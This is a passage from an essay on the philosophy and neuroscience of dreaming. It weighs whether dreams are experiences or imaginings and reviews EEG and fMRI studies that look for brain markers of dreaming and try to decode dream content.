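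It is also unclear how far these results apply to other dreams. In *The New Science of Dreaming*, Greenwood (2026) describes taking part in an experiment in which Konkoly asks about 50 people to twitch a cheek towards flashes, sounds and vibrations as they fall asleep. The hope is that some will keep responding once they are unconscious. If people can do this in non-lucid dreams, researchers may be able to question ordinary dreamers too.

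### People who act out their dreams

The best current evidence about ordinary dreams comes from people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, because the dreams they report on waking often match what they did in bed. *Investigation on Neurobiological Mechanisms of Dreaming in the New Decade* (2021) describes a study in which these patients' eyes also mostly moved in the direction of their actions. If a man reaches to his left during REM sleep, looks left as he does so, and then reports a dream of grabbing something on his left, he is unlikely to have invented the dream.

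Behaviour without a matching report is much weaker evidence. Healthy people also make emotional faces in REM sleep, but *Affect Across the Wake-Sleep Cycle* reports that these do not reliably go with emotions in their dreams. A sleeping person's smile may therefore be only a muscle movement.

### Why sceptics can still object

All this evidence depends on reports at some point. Researchers interpret a patient's kicks as part of a dreamed fight because he later describes one, and they treat an eye signal as a sign of experience because dreamers later say it was. A sceptic can accept that the sleeper did the sum and still deny that he was conscious of it. Sleepers can process the meaning of words, and researchers think most of this processing is automatic and unconscious, according to *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli*.

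But this defence removes the cassette theory's main attraction, its simplicity. The unconscious process would have to remember instructions from before sleep, understand a new question, work out the answer, choose the right signal, and later supply a memory that roughly matches. That is no simpler than saying the dreamer heard the question and answered it. As Dennett accepted, the same doubt would apply to waking life. If a memory of a dream could be a later insertion, so could the woman's memory of the toast she ate ten minutes ago.

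The philosopher Jennifer Windt discusses how far to trust dream reports in *Reporting dream experience* (2013) and in a later book, *Dreaming*. She thinks nobody can verify them independently, because every test relies on such reports at some point. In her view, dream researchers have to assume that reports are trustworthy, at least under good conditions, and this assumption is justified because it best explains why people report dreams at all.

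Ichikawa, in *Cartesian Epistemology without Cartesian Dreams?*, argues that she concedes too much. People generally know what they have just experienced, and others can learn it from their reports. Nobody demands independent proof of this in waking life. If everyone woke up and said they had experienced nothing, that would count against dream experience, so the reports people actually give must count in favour of it.

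I think Ichikawa is right that reports are evidence, but his first principle is least reliable when someone has just woken up. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* found that people recall fewer experiences when an alarm wakes them than when someone calls their name. So a person who reports nothing on waking may have had an experience and forgotten it.

Some philosophers still deny that dreams have any phenomenal character. In *Dreaming, Phenomenal Character, and Acquaintance*, Stoneham (2019) favours the view that the phenomenal character of seeing consists in a direct relation to the thing seen. A dreamer who seems to see an apple has no such relation to one. He argues that there is no theory-neutral evidence that dreams have phenomenal character, so we may choose the account of dreams that best fits our theory of seeing. Like Chihara and Fodor, he judges a claim by how well it fits a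 wider theory, but he reaches Malcolm's conclusion. However, dreamers have since signalled, from within the dream, when they could see something and when they could not. Having to explain these signals without any visual experience is a serious difficulty for a theory like Stoneham's.

### Imagining and perceiving

Even if dreams are experiences, they might be imaginings. Colin McGinn holds that dream images are products of imagination, not perceptions of any kind, even false ones. Ernest Sosa similarly holds that a woman who flees a lion in a dream only imagines, and does not believe, that she is in danger. Ichikawa has defended both claims. On this view, dreaming of a red apple has the phenomenal character of picturing red, which most people would distinguish from seeing it.

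Dreamed colour gives the view some support. Eric Schwitzgebel noticed that many people in the mid-twentieth century believed they dreamed in black and white, while people before and after that period mostly believed they dreamed in colour. The change coincided with black-and-white and then colour television. He thinks it more likely that opinions changed than that dreams did. One possible explanation is that dreamed things often have no definite colour, like a coat whose colour a novelist never mentions. However, few people in later studies reported this, and most said they dreamed in colour.

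One objection to the view that dreaming is imagining is that people can usually choose what they imagine but not what they dream. Ichikawa points to lucid dreamers, who steer their dreams, and argues that dreams are subject to the will even when nobody is exercising it. Cecily Whiteley replies that many people with aphantasia, a lifelong inability to form mental images at will, still have visual dreams. So if dreaming is imagining, some imagining must be passive and not depend on the ability to picture things deliberately.

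LaBerge and colleagues tested whether dreams resemble waking sensations by measuring eye movements. People's eyes can follow a slowly moving object smoothly, but they usually move in small jumps when following an imagined one. Six experienced lucid dreamers watched their own dreamed thumb trace circles or other paths, 27 times in all. While awake, they also watched their real thumb with their eyes open and an imagined thumb with their eyes closed.

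Their eyes moved smoothly in the dream, much as they did in waking sight. In the circle task, their eyes moved smoothly for about 22 percentage points more of the time when they dreamed of the thumb than when they imagined it while awake, and made about 1.4 fewer jumps per second. The differences between dreaming and seeing were smaller and not statistically reliable, but there were too few participants to show that the two are the same. One participant also imagined the moving thumb during a lucid dream, and her eyes moved in jumps again. Another dreamed that he was practising the task in the laboratory, without realising that he was asleep. His eyes traced the circle without jumps, which suggests that smooth tracking does not depend on lucidity.

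This is good evidence that dreaming differs from ordinary waking imagination. But the dreamers were also moving a dreamed arm, and some people can follow their own moving hand fairly smoothly with their eyes in complete darkness, so commands to the arm might have partly guided the dreamers' eyes. Windt also suggests that eye movements may help produce dream images instead of scanning images already there. A defender of the imagination view can also say that dreams are unusually intense imaginings. LaBerge and colleagues suggest that the brain's motion areas may be more active in dreams than in imagination, which would be a difference of degree.

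The sniffing experiment further complicates the comparison, because a scene that remains when the dreamer closes her dreamed eyes is unlike anything in normal sight and more like a mental image. Dreams therefore seem to resemble perception in some ways and imagination in others, and the mixture may vary between dreams.

### Whether seeing requires a world

The philosopher Alva Noë accepts that the brain may be enough for dreaming but denies that it is enough for perceiving. He regards seeing as a skilled activity that involves the body and its surroundings. As the woman moves her head, the apple on her table changes in appearance in ways she implicitly expects, and she can look again whenever she wants more detail. In *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë suggests that dreams lack the detail and stability of waking sight because the dreamer has no real object to look at again. Lucid dreamers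 often find, for example, that a line of text changes when they look away and read it again.

Revonsuo draws the opposite conclusion from dreams. He holds that the brain can simulate a world while almost cut off from its surroundings, so experiencing a world cannot require interaction with real things. Melanie Rosen supports this with the eye-tracking results, arguing that many dreams imitate interaction with a stable world, including the way people search a scene with their eyes. At least in LaBerge's study, the dreamed thumb was steady enough for the dreamer's eyes to follow.

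The instability of dreams cannot prove Noë right, because the sleeping brain also differs from the waking one in its chemistry and activity. Text in a dream might change because the dreamer's brain fails to keep it stable, rather than because there is no real page. A dream as rich and stable as an hour of waking life would be harder for him to explain, but nobody can check a remembered dream closely enough to establish that it was that rich and stable.

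Windt thinks dreams do not settle the dispute. She describes dreamers as "weakly embodied", since their bodies still twitch, breathe and send signals to the brain. Revonsuo's argument needs the dreaming brain to be isolated, and these signals mean that it is not. Dreams also vary too much in their detail, and in how much outside stimuli affect them, to serve as a single example for either side. Windt is right that the isolation is incomplete, but a twitching leg does not explain why a dreamed apple looks red. Bodily signals might help explain dreamers' sense of having a body without explaining most of what they see.

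### What each outcome would do to the argument from dreams

If Malcolm or Dennett were right, the input version and the object version would both fail at the first step, because a sleeper would have no sensations and be aware of nothing red. The content version would fail too, since there would be no experience during sleep missing from the recordings. But physicalists could no longer cite dreams as evidence that the brain can produce sensations by itself, and would have to rely on waking cases, such as Penfield's patients and people with Charles Bonnet syndrome.

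If dreams are imaginings, the input version proves very little. Everyone knows that people can picture an apple with their eyes shut, and few would see this as a threat to physicalism. The object version would become less convincing, because picturing a unicorn does not seem to require a unicorn, physical or not. The content version would still apply, since one can ask where the content of an imagining is, just as one can with a sensation.

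If Noë is right, physicalists cannot infer from dreams that the brain alone is enough for waking sight. This would not help dualists, because Noë thinks waking sight also depends on the body and its surroundings, which are physical too.

The evidence best supports the view that at least some dreams are experiences during sleep, and that some of them resemble seeing more closely than ordinary imagination does. So the first premise of the input version is true of those dreams, and in the object version there is still a seemingly red thing to explain. But this is no reason, in either version, to think that the brain was not producing the experience. Judging that requires knowing whether brain activity changes when a dream begins and ends, and whether it varies with the dream's content.

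## Whether brain activity shows that a person is dreaming

If the woman dreamed of an apple at three in the morning, her brain should have been doing something that it does not do in dreamless sleep. Physicalists must expect this because they hold that no experience begins or ends without a physical change. Eccles expected it too, because he thought the mind can work only through an active cortex. For a few years in the 1950s, researchers thought they had found the difference.

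### Dream reports from REM and NREM sleep

In 1957 William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman reported that people described dreams after 80 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7 per cent of awakenings from NREM sleep. These figures made it natural to equate REM sleep with dreaming.

The NREM figure soon rose when David Foulkes asked "What was going through your mind?" instead of "What were you dreaming?", which encouraged people to mention thoughts and faint images as well as stories. The usual averages of about 82 per cent for REM sleep and 43 per cent for NREM sleep come from Tore Nielsen's review of 35 studies from 1953 to 2000, but by the 1990s the NREM figure had reached about 60 per cent. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* finds nearly the same rates, 83 and 60 per cent, in studies since 2000. Some defenders of the older view suggested that people woken from NREM sleep were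 remembering dreams from an earlier REM period, but Foulkes got dream reports from sleepers who had not yet had one.

Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, describe the DREAM database, which combines 20 sets of recordings from 505 people and 2,643 awakenings. It divides NREM sleep into N1, the drowsy start of sleep, N2, which is light sleep, and N3, the deep sleep with the most slow waves. The researchers could classify 1,550 awakenings by both sleep stage and type of report:

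| Sleep stage | Awakenings | Experience recalled | Experience without recall | No experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 110 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| N2 | 861 | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| N3 | 64 | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| REM | 515 | 81% | 2% | 17% |

Sleep stage alone cannot show whether someone was dreaming. People woken from REM sleep reported no dream about one time in six, and people woken from deep sleep reported a dream nearly half the time.

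### Comparing sleepers within one stage

Comparing REM sleep with deep sleep cannot isolate dreaming, because brain chemistry, muscle tone and eye movements also differ between the two. A better test compares, within a single sleep stage, the moments before people report a dream with the moments before they report nothing. Researchers collect enough of both by waking sleepers many times and asking what they were just experiencing, a method called serial awakening.

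Siclari, Baird and colleagues reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017). In the first experiment, they woke 32 people a total of 233 times. For the second, they trained seven people for two weeks to describe their dreams, then woke them a total of 815 times over many nights. Each sleeper wore 256 electrodes, and the researchers used a computer model to estimate where in the cortex the signals arose. A 1.5-second sound woke the sleepers, who stayed on their backs with their eyes closed and answered questions over an intercom. They could report an experience and describe it, report an experience but say they could not recall what it was, or report no experience.

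The researchers then examined brain activity in the 20 seconds before the sound, mainly slow activity between one and four cycles per second. In NREM sleep, slow waves reflect large groups of brain cells firing together, falling silent together and firing again. Siclari and colleagues think that experience requires communication between cortical areas, and that the silent periods interrupt it.

In one region at the back of the cortex, slow activity was lower before people reported an experience than before they reported none. The researchers called this region the posterior "hot zone", and it includes much of the occipital lobes, which deal with vision, and neighbouring parts of the parietal lobes. It could be free of slow waves while the rest of the cortex still produced them, which would explain how people can dream in NREM sleep even though their EEG as a whole looks nothing like a waking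 person's.

REM sleep gave a similar result, but from only ten people, because few sleepers wake from REM sleep and report nothing. The findings for fast activity, above 20 cycles per second, were less consistent. Before dream reports in NREM sleep, it increased in the hot zone and in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. In REM sleep, it increased in the frontal and temporal lobes but not in the hot zone.

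Fast activity also varied with what the seven trained sleepers had dreamed in REM sleep. It was higher in a face-sensitive area when the dream contained a face, and in Wernicke's area, which helps people understand language, when the dream contained speech. Dreams with a definite setting were associated with activity in the right parietal cortex, and dreams of moving with activity near an area that responds to the sight of moving bodies. These differences were small and only just passed the usual statistical threshold. *Fear in dreams and in wakefulness* reports a similar result from 12 people woken from N2 sleep. When they reported fear, the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, had shown less slow and more fast activity. These links fit the evidence from brain injuries that dreams and waking experience share brain areas, but inferring a dream's content from a recording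 is much harder than finding such links.

In their third experiment, Siclari and colleagues tried to predict dreams before the sleepers woke. They recorded seven new people for a night to learn each person's normal range of slow and fast activity. On the next two nights, a computer monitored electrodes over the hot zone during NREM sleep. It predicted a dream and woke the sleeper if slow activity was in the lowest 15 per cent of that person's range and fast activity was in the highest 15 per cent. If both were at the opposite extremes, it predicted no experience and woke the sleeper. It was right in 33 of 36 predictions of a dream and 21 of 26 predictions of no experience, or 87 per cent overall.

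This is impressive because the computer made each prediction before the sleeper said anything. But it made predictions only at extreme moments. Slow activity over the hot zone was on average ten times as strong before predictions of no experience as before predictions of a dream. The result therefore does not show how well the method would work at an ordinary moment of the night.

### A blinded test

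Siclari and colleagues knew which recordings went with which reports when they analysed their first two experiments. Researchers who know this can unintentionally favour the analysis that gives the answer they expect. Antti Revonsuo had proposed a stricter standard called the Dream Catcher test. He argued that scientists who really understood how the brain produces experience should be able to tell from a recording alone what a sleeper is experiencing.

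*The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020) attempted a much easier version, which required only telling dreaming from dreamless sleep. One team, which included Revonsuo, collected recordings and reports from nine people in Finland. It gave a second team 54 one-minute recordings of N2 and N3 sleep. Half came from before the sleeper reported a dream, and half from before the sleeper reported experiencing nothing. The second team did not know which were which.

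The analysts first sorted all 54 recordings without help and got 29 right, about as many as they would have by guessing. Their computer program had mostly grouped the recordings by person. The first team then told them which recordings formed pairs, each with one dream and one dreamless recording from the same sleeper, and the analysts got 16 of 27 pairs right. They did no better after learning which pairs came from the same person. Next, they were told how each person's recordings divided into three of one kind and three of the other, and they identified the kinds correctly for four of the nine people. Finally, they received all the dream recordings in one group and all the dreamless ones in another, and had to say which group was which. They got this wrong using the measures from the earlier studies, including activity in the hot zone.

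The last step was a single guess, so the analysts had an even chance of getting it wrong if the measures were uninformative. The failure is still informative, because a strong and general marker should have stood out once 27 recordings of each kind had been averaged. But the experiment was too small to rule out a weaker marker. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only a difference of at least 1.3 standard deviations, while the statistics in the 2017 paper imply a difference in slow activity of about half a standard deviation. The recordings also came from only 25 electrodes, too few to locate the hot zone precisely. The published version of the paper replaced "disconfirm" in an earlier title with "failed to detect", which is more accurate.

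The two experiments also studied different dreams. Wong and colleagues used only static dreams, such as a single unchanging scene, from the first hours of the night, whereas Siclari and colleagues accepted any experience. A faint image may affect brain activity less than a long, eventful dream does.

Wong and colleagues suggest another reason for the disagreement. Slow activity may reflect how deeply someone is asleep, not whether she is dreaming. N2 and N3 each cover a wide range of depths, and people report fewer dreams from deeper sleep. A computer that wakes people when their sleep is shallowest would then collect more dream reports even if the hot zone had no special role. In the blinded experiment, the dream and dreamless recordings contained nearly equal amounts of N2 and N3 sleep, which may have removed the difference in slow activity between them.

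But this precaution could also have hidden a real effect. If slow waves at the back of the brain prevent experience, choosing recordings with similar amounts of slow-wave sleep removes part of the difference the researchers were looking for.

Other evidence on sleep depth is mixed. In the DREAM database, reports of an experience became less likely as NREM sleep deepened. But in the studies since 2000, people recalled experiences after 53 per cent of awakenings from N2 sleep and 51 per cent from N3, although N3 has far more slow waves. Siclari and colleagues can answer that only slow waves in the hot zone matter, but they would then have to explain why the hot zone is free of slow waves about as often in N3 as in N2.

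Several earlier studies found less slow activity before dream reports, but they differed on whether the reduction was at the front, centre or sides of the head. In *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, Ruby (2020) counts 14 earlier studies with the same basic method and inconsistent results, and criticises the 2017 paper for citing none of them.

### Forgotten dreams and white dreams

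Ruby's deeper objection is the one Watts raised against Locke, that someone who reports nothing may have dreamed and forgotten it. The "no experience" recordings may therefore include both dreamless sleep and forgotten dreams. If so, the experiments compare remembering with not remembering, and the hot zone may have more to do with memory than with experience. Ruby points out that the hot zone includes part of the temporo-parietal junction, which helps people remember events. People who often recall their dreams have more activity in that junction, even while awake.

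She concludes that researchers would need to compare dreaming with sleep they know to be dreamless, which they cannot do without a reliable marker of dreaming. Taken strictly, this standard would make it impossible to discover a marker, since researchers would already need one to find one. They have to begin with reports and then ask whether memory can explain the pattern they find.

Siclari and colleagues used white dreams, which people are sure they had but whose content they cannot recall, to test whether the hot zone matters only for remembering what happened in a dream. If so, activity there should be similar before white dreams and before reports of no experience. Instead, slow activity in the hot zone was lower before white dreams than before reports of no experience, and did not differ reliably between white dreams and dreams that people could describe. Dreams that people could describe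 involved more fast activity in frontal and parietal areas than white dreams did. This suggests that one set of areas supports the experience and another helps the sleeper remember it.

This is a good reply, but it does not remove the problem entirely. A person who reports a white dream has forgotten what she dreamed but remembers that she dreamed. Someone who reports nothing may have forgotten both. If so, the hot zone might help preserve the bare memory of having dreamed.

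Researchers also seem to define white dreams differently. White dreams make up 8 per cent of reports from N2 sleep in the DREAM database, but average 22 per cent across the studies that *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* reviews. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* divides them by whether the forgotten experience seemed rich or simple, and adds a separate category for minimal experiences. A person who had a minimal experience might easily answer "nothing" if an interviewer offered only three choices.

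People woken from NREM sleep report dreams about 20 percentage points more often when they are called by name than when an alarm wakes them, so many reports of nothing after an alarm are probably forgotten dreams. Siclari and colleagues used an alarm. Such forgetting would usually blur a real difference in brain activity between dreaming and dreamless sleep, but it could also create a false one if slow activity before the alarm makes people more likely to forget.

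One experiment that changed slow activity directly has the same ambiguity. The researchers played sounds timed to strengthen sleepers' slow waves, and the sleepers then gave more reports of white dreams and of no experience. The stronger waves may have suppressed experiences or made them harder to remember.

### People who act during deep sleep

Sleepwalking and similar episodes provide a partial check on memory, because an observer can see what a sleeper does. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, studied 22 people prone to these episodes, which are incomplete awakenings from NREM sleep. The patients slept in the laboratory for a night, then stayed awake for 25 hours before sleeping there again. During the second sleep, the researchers played increasingly loud tones to provoke episodes. Most episodes lasted less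 than half a minute, and nobody left the bed.

The researchers interviewed patients immediately after 57 episodes. Patients described an experience after 32 of them, said they had experienced something but could not recall it after 14, and reported nothing after 11. One patient thought she had to save ladybirds from dying, and another was looking for a baby daughter who had fallen off the bed. Fifteen of the 32 descriptions clearly matched what the patient had done during the episode, which makes it unlikely that those patients invented the experience on waking.

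In the 20 seconds before patients began to move, the back of the cortex showed less slow and more fast activity when they later reported an experience than when they reported nothing. This area largely overlapped with the hot zone. When patients reported an experience but had forgotten its content, the difference from episodes without experience was similar but weaker. Activity in and around the right hippocampus, which is important for memory, was greater when patients remembered the content. These results support Siclari and colleagues' distinction between having an experience and remembering it.

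Siclari also led this research and used the same methods, so the results are not an independent confirmation. The "no experience" group contained only 11 episodes, from seven patients. In ten of them, the patient had shown some sign of surprise, such as looking around. One patient had sat up with a frightened face but remembered only turning over in bed. He may have acted without any experience, or felt fear and lost all memory of it. Cataldi and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational and that other studies need to confirm it.

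### The effect of waking up

A sleeper has to wake before she can report whether she was dreaming, and waking changes brain activity. Stephan, Cataldi and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical activity upon awakening from sleep reveals consistent spatio-temporal gradients*, recorded 1,073 full and partial awakenings, again with 256 electrodes. When people woke naturally from NREM sleep, slow activity surged about a second before they moved, and fast activity peaked about six seconds afterwards. The increase in fast activity began at the front of the cortex and reached the visual areas at the back last.

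This order helps the case for the hot zone. If its activation before dream reports were only the beginning of waking, the front of the cortex should have become active first. But Stephan and colleagues also found that people felt less sleepy after an alarm if their brains had shown signs of arousal before it. An alert person may be better at remembering a dream before it fades, so a brief arousal shortly before the alarm could increase dream reports even if it were unrelated to dreaming.

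Electrodes inside the brain can track these changes more precisely than electrodes on the scalp. *The Awakening Brain is Characterized by a Widespread and Spatiotemporally Heterogeneous Increase* (2025) describes recordings from 18 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes before surgery. As they woke naturally in the morning, fast activity increased across much of the brain, but at different times in different places. The study did not examine whether they had been dreaming. Similar recordings combined with serial awakening could test whether slow waves stop in the hot zone during a dream.

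### Prediction in a larger sample

The DREAM database lets researchers look for a marker in many more sleepers. Using six of its sets of recordings, Wong and colleagues trained computer programs to separate recordings that preceded a report of an experience from those that preceded a report of nothing. Each program's score was, in effect, how often it would rate the first kind as more dreamlike when given one recording of each kind. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best average score was 0.70 for REM sleep and 0.59 for NREM sleep.

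Both results were better than chance, so the EEG contains some information about whether people will report an experience. But a score of 0.59 is far too low to tell whether a particular sleeper is dreaming. The programs used only the three electrodes that all six sets had in common. Only one of these was at the back of the head, so the programs could not test the hot zone properly. Some of the recordings also came from Siclari's own work.

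The database also showed that NREM sleep looked slightly more like waking before people reported an experience. This might mean that NREM dreams occur when parts of the brain become more wake-like. Lighter sleep could also produce this pattern simply by making dreams easier to recall.

Other researchers have measured how varied the EEG signal is, since a more varied signal might accompany a richer experience. In *EEG Signal Diversity Varies With Sleep Stage and Aspects of Dream Experience*, people stayed awake all night and then slept in the laboratory, where researchers repeatedly woke them. According to the review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, the signal became less varied in deeper sleep but did not differ between times when people reported a dream and times when they reported nothing. Activity at the back of the brain was more varied during dreams that people rated as more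 sensory, but the same research group did not find this in a later study.

### The front or the back of the cortex

Whether the hot zone marks dreaming also matters to a wider dispute about consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many areas at once, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Supporters of integrated information theory expect the main correlates of consciousness to be at the back, where the connections seem better suited to forming a single integrated system. Giulio Tononi, who created integrated information theory, is the senior author of the 2017 dream study.

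Experiments on waking people often find frontal activity when someone notices a picture. But the person usually has to pay attention, make a decision and press a button, and the frontal activity may come from those tasks. A dreamer has no experimental task and little sensory input. If she sees an apple in a dream without any change in frontal activity, that would suggest frontal activity is not needed for seeing.

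Lampros Perogamvros, one of Tononi's co-authors, said in The Scientist's *Scientists Identify More Precise Neural Correlates of Dreaming* that a restricted region at the back of the brain supports consciousness, rather than a broad network that includes the front. The sleep researcher Robert Stickgold thought this went too far. He compared it to explaining how people sign their names by talking about the thumb and index finger and ignoring the brain.

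Stickgold's caution fits the evidence better. The hot zone experiments show where average activity differed, but an area can be necessary for dreaming even if its activity differs little between the two conditions. Fast activity at the front of the brain increased before dream reports in REM sleep, and it was greater when dreams consisted more of thoughts than of sensations. Siclari and colleagues allow that frontal areas may contribute to conscious thought, or to knowing that one is dreaming. They also cannot rule out that parts of the hot zone help generate dreams without supporting the experience itself.

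Both sides need to explain why some of Solms's patients stopped dreaming after damage towards the back of the brain or deep in the frontal lobes. But people with the frontal injuries are still conscious when awake, so the damaged fibres may help to start dreams without being needed for experience in general.

In 2025 a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published a direct test of the two theories. Supporters of each had agreed in advance what their theory predicted. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects and other images for different lengths of time, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the brain. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, which favoured integrated information theory, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony between areas there that the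 theory also predicted. The prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw, as workspace theory requires, but not about every feature tested. It also mostly lacked the burst of activity that the theory predicted when an image disappeared.

The results therefore challenged both theories. But they came from people who were awake and looking at pictures, so they cannot show what a dream requires. Dream studies examine experience without pictures or tasks, and on balance they suggest that the back of the cortex is more important for the sensory side of experience, though they do not show that it is enough by itself.

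### What a failed prediction shows

In the blinded experiment, the analysts could not tell recordings of dreaming brains from recordings of dreamless ones. Someone might take this as evidence for a non-physical mind, since perhaps the dream was not in the brain at all.

The experiment does not support this, because two brains can differ while their EEGs look the same. The analysts mainly measured the strength of the combined signal from many cells at different frequencies. One group of cells might be active during a dream and a neighbouring group during dreamless sleep, with almost no effect on the total. An electrode on the scalp could easily have missed the changes that Logothetis found in single cells.

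All 27 dreams in the blinded experiment came from people whose brains were active. To show that a sensation can occur without the brain, a dualist would need a dream that happened without the relevant activity, and a recording sensitive enough to have detected that activity.

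## Whether brain activity shows what a person is dreaming

The content version of the argument from dreams is about whether brain activity can show that the woman was dreaming of an apple, not just that she was dreaming. Eccles claimed that brain activity gives no evidence of a dream's content, but he cited no experiment to support this. Researchers in Kyoto published a test of his claim in 2013.

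### Objects in the first minutes of sleep

In *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep*, Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2013) studied three men who slept in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The men also wore EEG electrodes. Using serial awakening, the researchers woke them each time a few minutes after they fell asleep, until each man had given at least 200 reports of something visual. They chose the start of sleep because REM sleep takes about 90 minutes to arrive, so collecting that many reports from it would have been very slow. Science News' *Dream contents deciphered by computer* quotes a man who saw a boy, a girl and a mother in some sort of hall, and who didn't think there was any colour.

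The researchers picked out the nouns in these reports and grouped them, so that "boy" and "man" both counted as "male". This gave about 20 categories for each sleeper. The men then lay awake in the scanner and looked at photographs from the internet of things in each category. From these waking scans, a computer learned to tell the categories apart two at a time, using a sum of this form:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

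Each *x* is the activity in one small block of visual cortex. The computer chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is positive when the man looks at, for example, a photograph of a person and negative when he looks at a car. The researchers applied this program, called a decoder, with the same weights to brain activity from the last nine seconds of sleep before each awakening. The decoder was trained only on waking scans, so it could succeed only if dreaming of a person produced activity somewhat like the activity produced by seeing one.

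According to Horikawa and Kamitani's *睡眠中の脳活動パターンからの夢の内容の解読*, a Japanese-language account of the experiment, the decoder beat chance for 137 of the 405 pairs of categories that the researchers could test. Luck alone would produce about 20 such pairs at the usual statistical threshold. When the decoder judged whether a single category was present, it beat chance for 18 of 60 categories, where luck would give about three. Activity in an area that responds to faces was best for detecting people, and activity in an area that responds to places was best for detecting streets and buildings.

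Science News reports that the decoder chose correctly between two objects 70 per cent of the time, while Smithsonian Magazine gives 60 per cent. The lower figure appears to be the average for all the pairs, and the higher one the average for a subset that the decoder could distinguish well. A review, *The new science of sleep*, says the decoder predicted what people had dreamed with 70 per cent accuracy. This makes it sound more powerful than it was, since guessing between two objects would be right half the time.

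The experiment did not test colour, shape, emotion or REM sleep. The researchers released a video of overlaid photographs that change with the decoder's output, but the photographs show only which categories scored highest, not what the dream looked like. If the woman had taken part, the decoder might have scored "fruit" higher than "car", but it could not have shown that the fruit was red.

The method also required the researchers to choose the categories from the dream reports. In *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding*, Horikawa and Kamitani (2016) avoided this by reanalysing the scans of two of the three men with an image-recognition program whose eight layers respond to increasingly complex features of a picture. They trained a decoder to predict these features from scans of the men looking at 1,200 photographs, then applied it to the dream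 scans. They compared each prediction with the average features of the object the man had reported and with those of another object, drawn from 15,314 possibilities. The reported object was the better match more often than expected by chance, especially when the decoder used the higher visual areas.

This makes it less likely that the first result depended on a lucky choice of categories. But the researchers averaged the scans from every awakening at which a man reported the same object, so the test did not identify the content of individual dreams. It also compared dreams with the average features of a category, so it was poorly suited to detecting colour or contrast. Both analyses came from the same laboratory and used the same sleepers.

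### Pictures and films of dreams

Computers have since become much better at reconstructing what awake people see. Researchers can train them on thousands of scans, each paired with the photograph the person was viewing, and compare every reconstruction with the original. Dreams provide no original image for comparison, and a night in the scanner yields only a few dream reports.

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Making Your Dreams A Reality*, tried to extend this success to dreams. They trained a program on scans of eight awake people who had looked at more than 64,000 images, then gave it 3.3 hours of scans from three other, sleeping people. The program produced a series of pictures, and a language model turned captions of those pictures into a story for a film. NASW's *Dream decoding* describes the team's aim more modestly, as visualising the rough outline of a dream.

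The sleepers clearly remembered five dream scenes, and the researchers analysed three in detail. They tested whether the pictures from a sleeper's scans matched that person's description better than pictures from the other two sleepers' scans did. The difference was statistically significant for a dream of cats and one of people running, but not for one of snowboarding. The program performed worse on the other two scenes, which involved milk tea and fruit.

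These results are weak evidence that the program decoded the dreams. Because the comparison scans came from other people, any lasting difference between the sleepers' brains could have made one person's pictures look more cat-like than another's. A fairer test would compare different dreams of the same person. The films are also more coherent than the scans justify, because the program generates a picture from any scan and the language model is instructed to connect the pictures smoothly.

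*Dream2Image* (Bellec, 2025) presents another collection of dream pictures, alongside EEG recordings of 38 people. The image generator DALL·E 3 made the pictures from 129 written dream reports, not from brain activity. They illustrate what people said, though they might help to train a future decoder.

Brain activity recorded during REM sleep gives some evidence of what a person is dreaming. In *Pre-sleep experiences shape neural activity and dream content in the sleeping brain*, people listened to different audiobooks before sleep. Their brain activity during REM sleep carried information about which book they had heard, and carried more when they dreamed about the book. Raters who did not know which book each person had heard could identify it from the dream reports. However, a sleeping brain may also process a memory without dreaming, so the activity may not have been part of the dream.

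No method yet reads ordinary dreams in detail. Wong and colleagues write that linking EEG patterns to specific dream content needs more research. According to CORDIS, the European research project DreamCode still aims to read dream content from EEG.

### A clenched hand

Studying lucid dreamers can solve one of the decoder's problems, because researchers can ask them beforehand to dream of something specific. In *Dreamed movement elicits activation in the sensorimotor cortex*, Dresler, Koch and colleagues (2011) asked lucid dreamers to signal with their eyes and clench a dreamed hand, and recorded their brain activity as they did so. Bangor Daily News' *dream movements translate to real life* (2011) reports that only two of them had lucid dreams in these conditions. One was in an fMRI scanner, and the other wore sensors that use near-infrared light to measure activity near the brain's surface.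 Each completed the task in two dreams.

In both men, dreaming of clenching the left hand activated the part of the cortex that controls that hand. According to Live Science's *Brain Scans Offer Peek Into People's Dreams*, the activation was about half as strong as when they clenched it while awake, or covered a smaller area. The Max Planck Society's *Scientists measure dream content for the first time* adds that the region also reacts when an awake person imagines the movement. The scans linked activity to a particular dreamed action, but could not show by themselves whether the dream was more like moving the hand or imagining the movement.

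Two successful participants are very few, even for a field in which most evidence comes from case studies, as *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness* notes. The finding is more convincing alongside the experiment in which an electric current over the same region reduced dreamed movement. *Modulating dream experience* reports that the reduction, compared with a sham treatment, was clearest for repetitive actions. But clenching a hand is an action, so part of the result may come from activity that sends commands to the muscles, which makes it weaker evidence about a sensation such as red.

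### What injuries remove from dreams

Brain injuries show more about which areas a dream's content depends on. About 110 of Solms's patients said they had stopped dreaming altogether, and nine of these had the deep frontal injuries. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)*, however, states that loss of dreaming most often follows frontal damage like that of a lobotomy. The sources may disagree partly because they count different patients, since surgeons lobotomized thousands of people.

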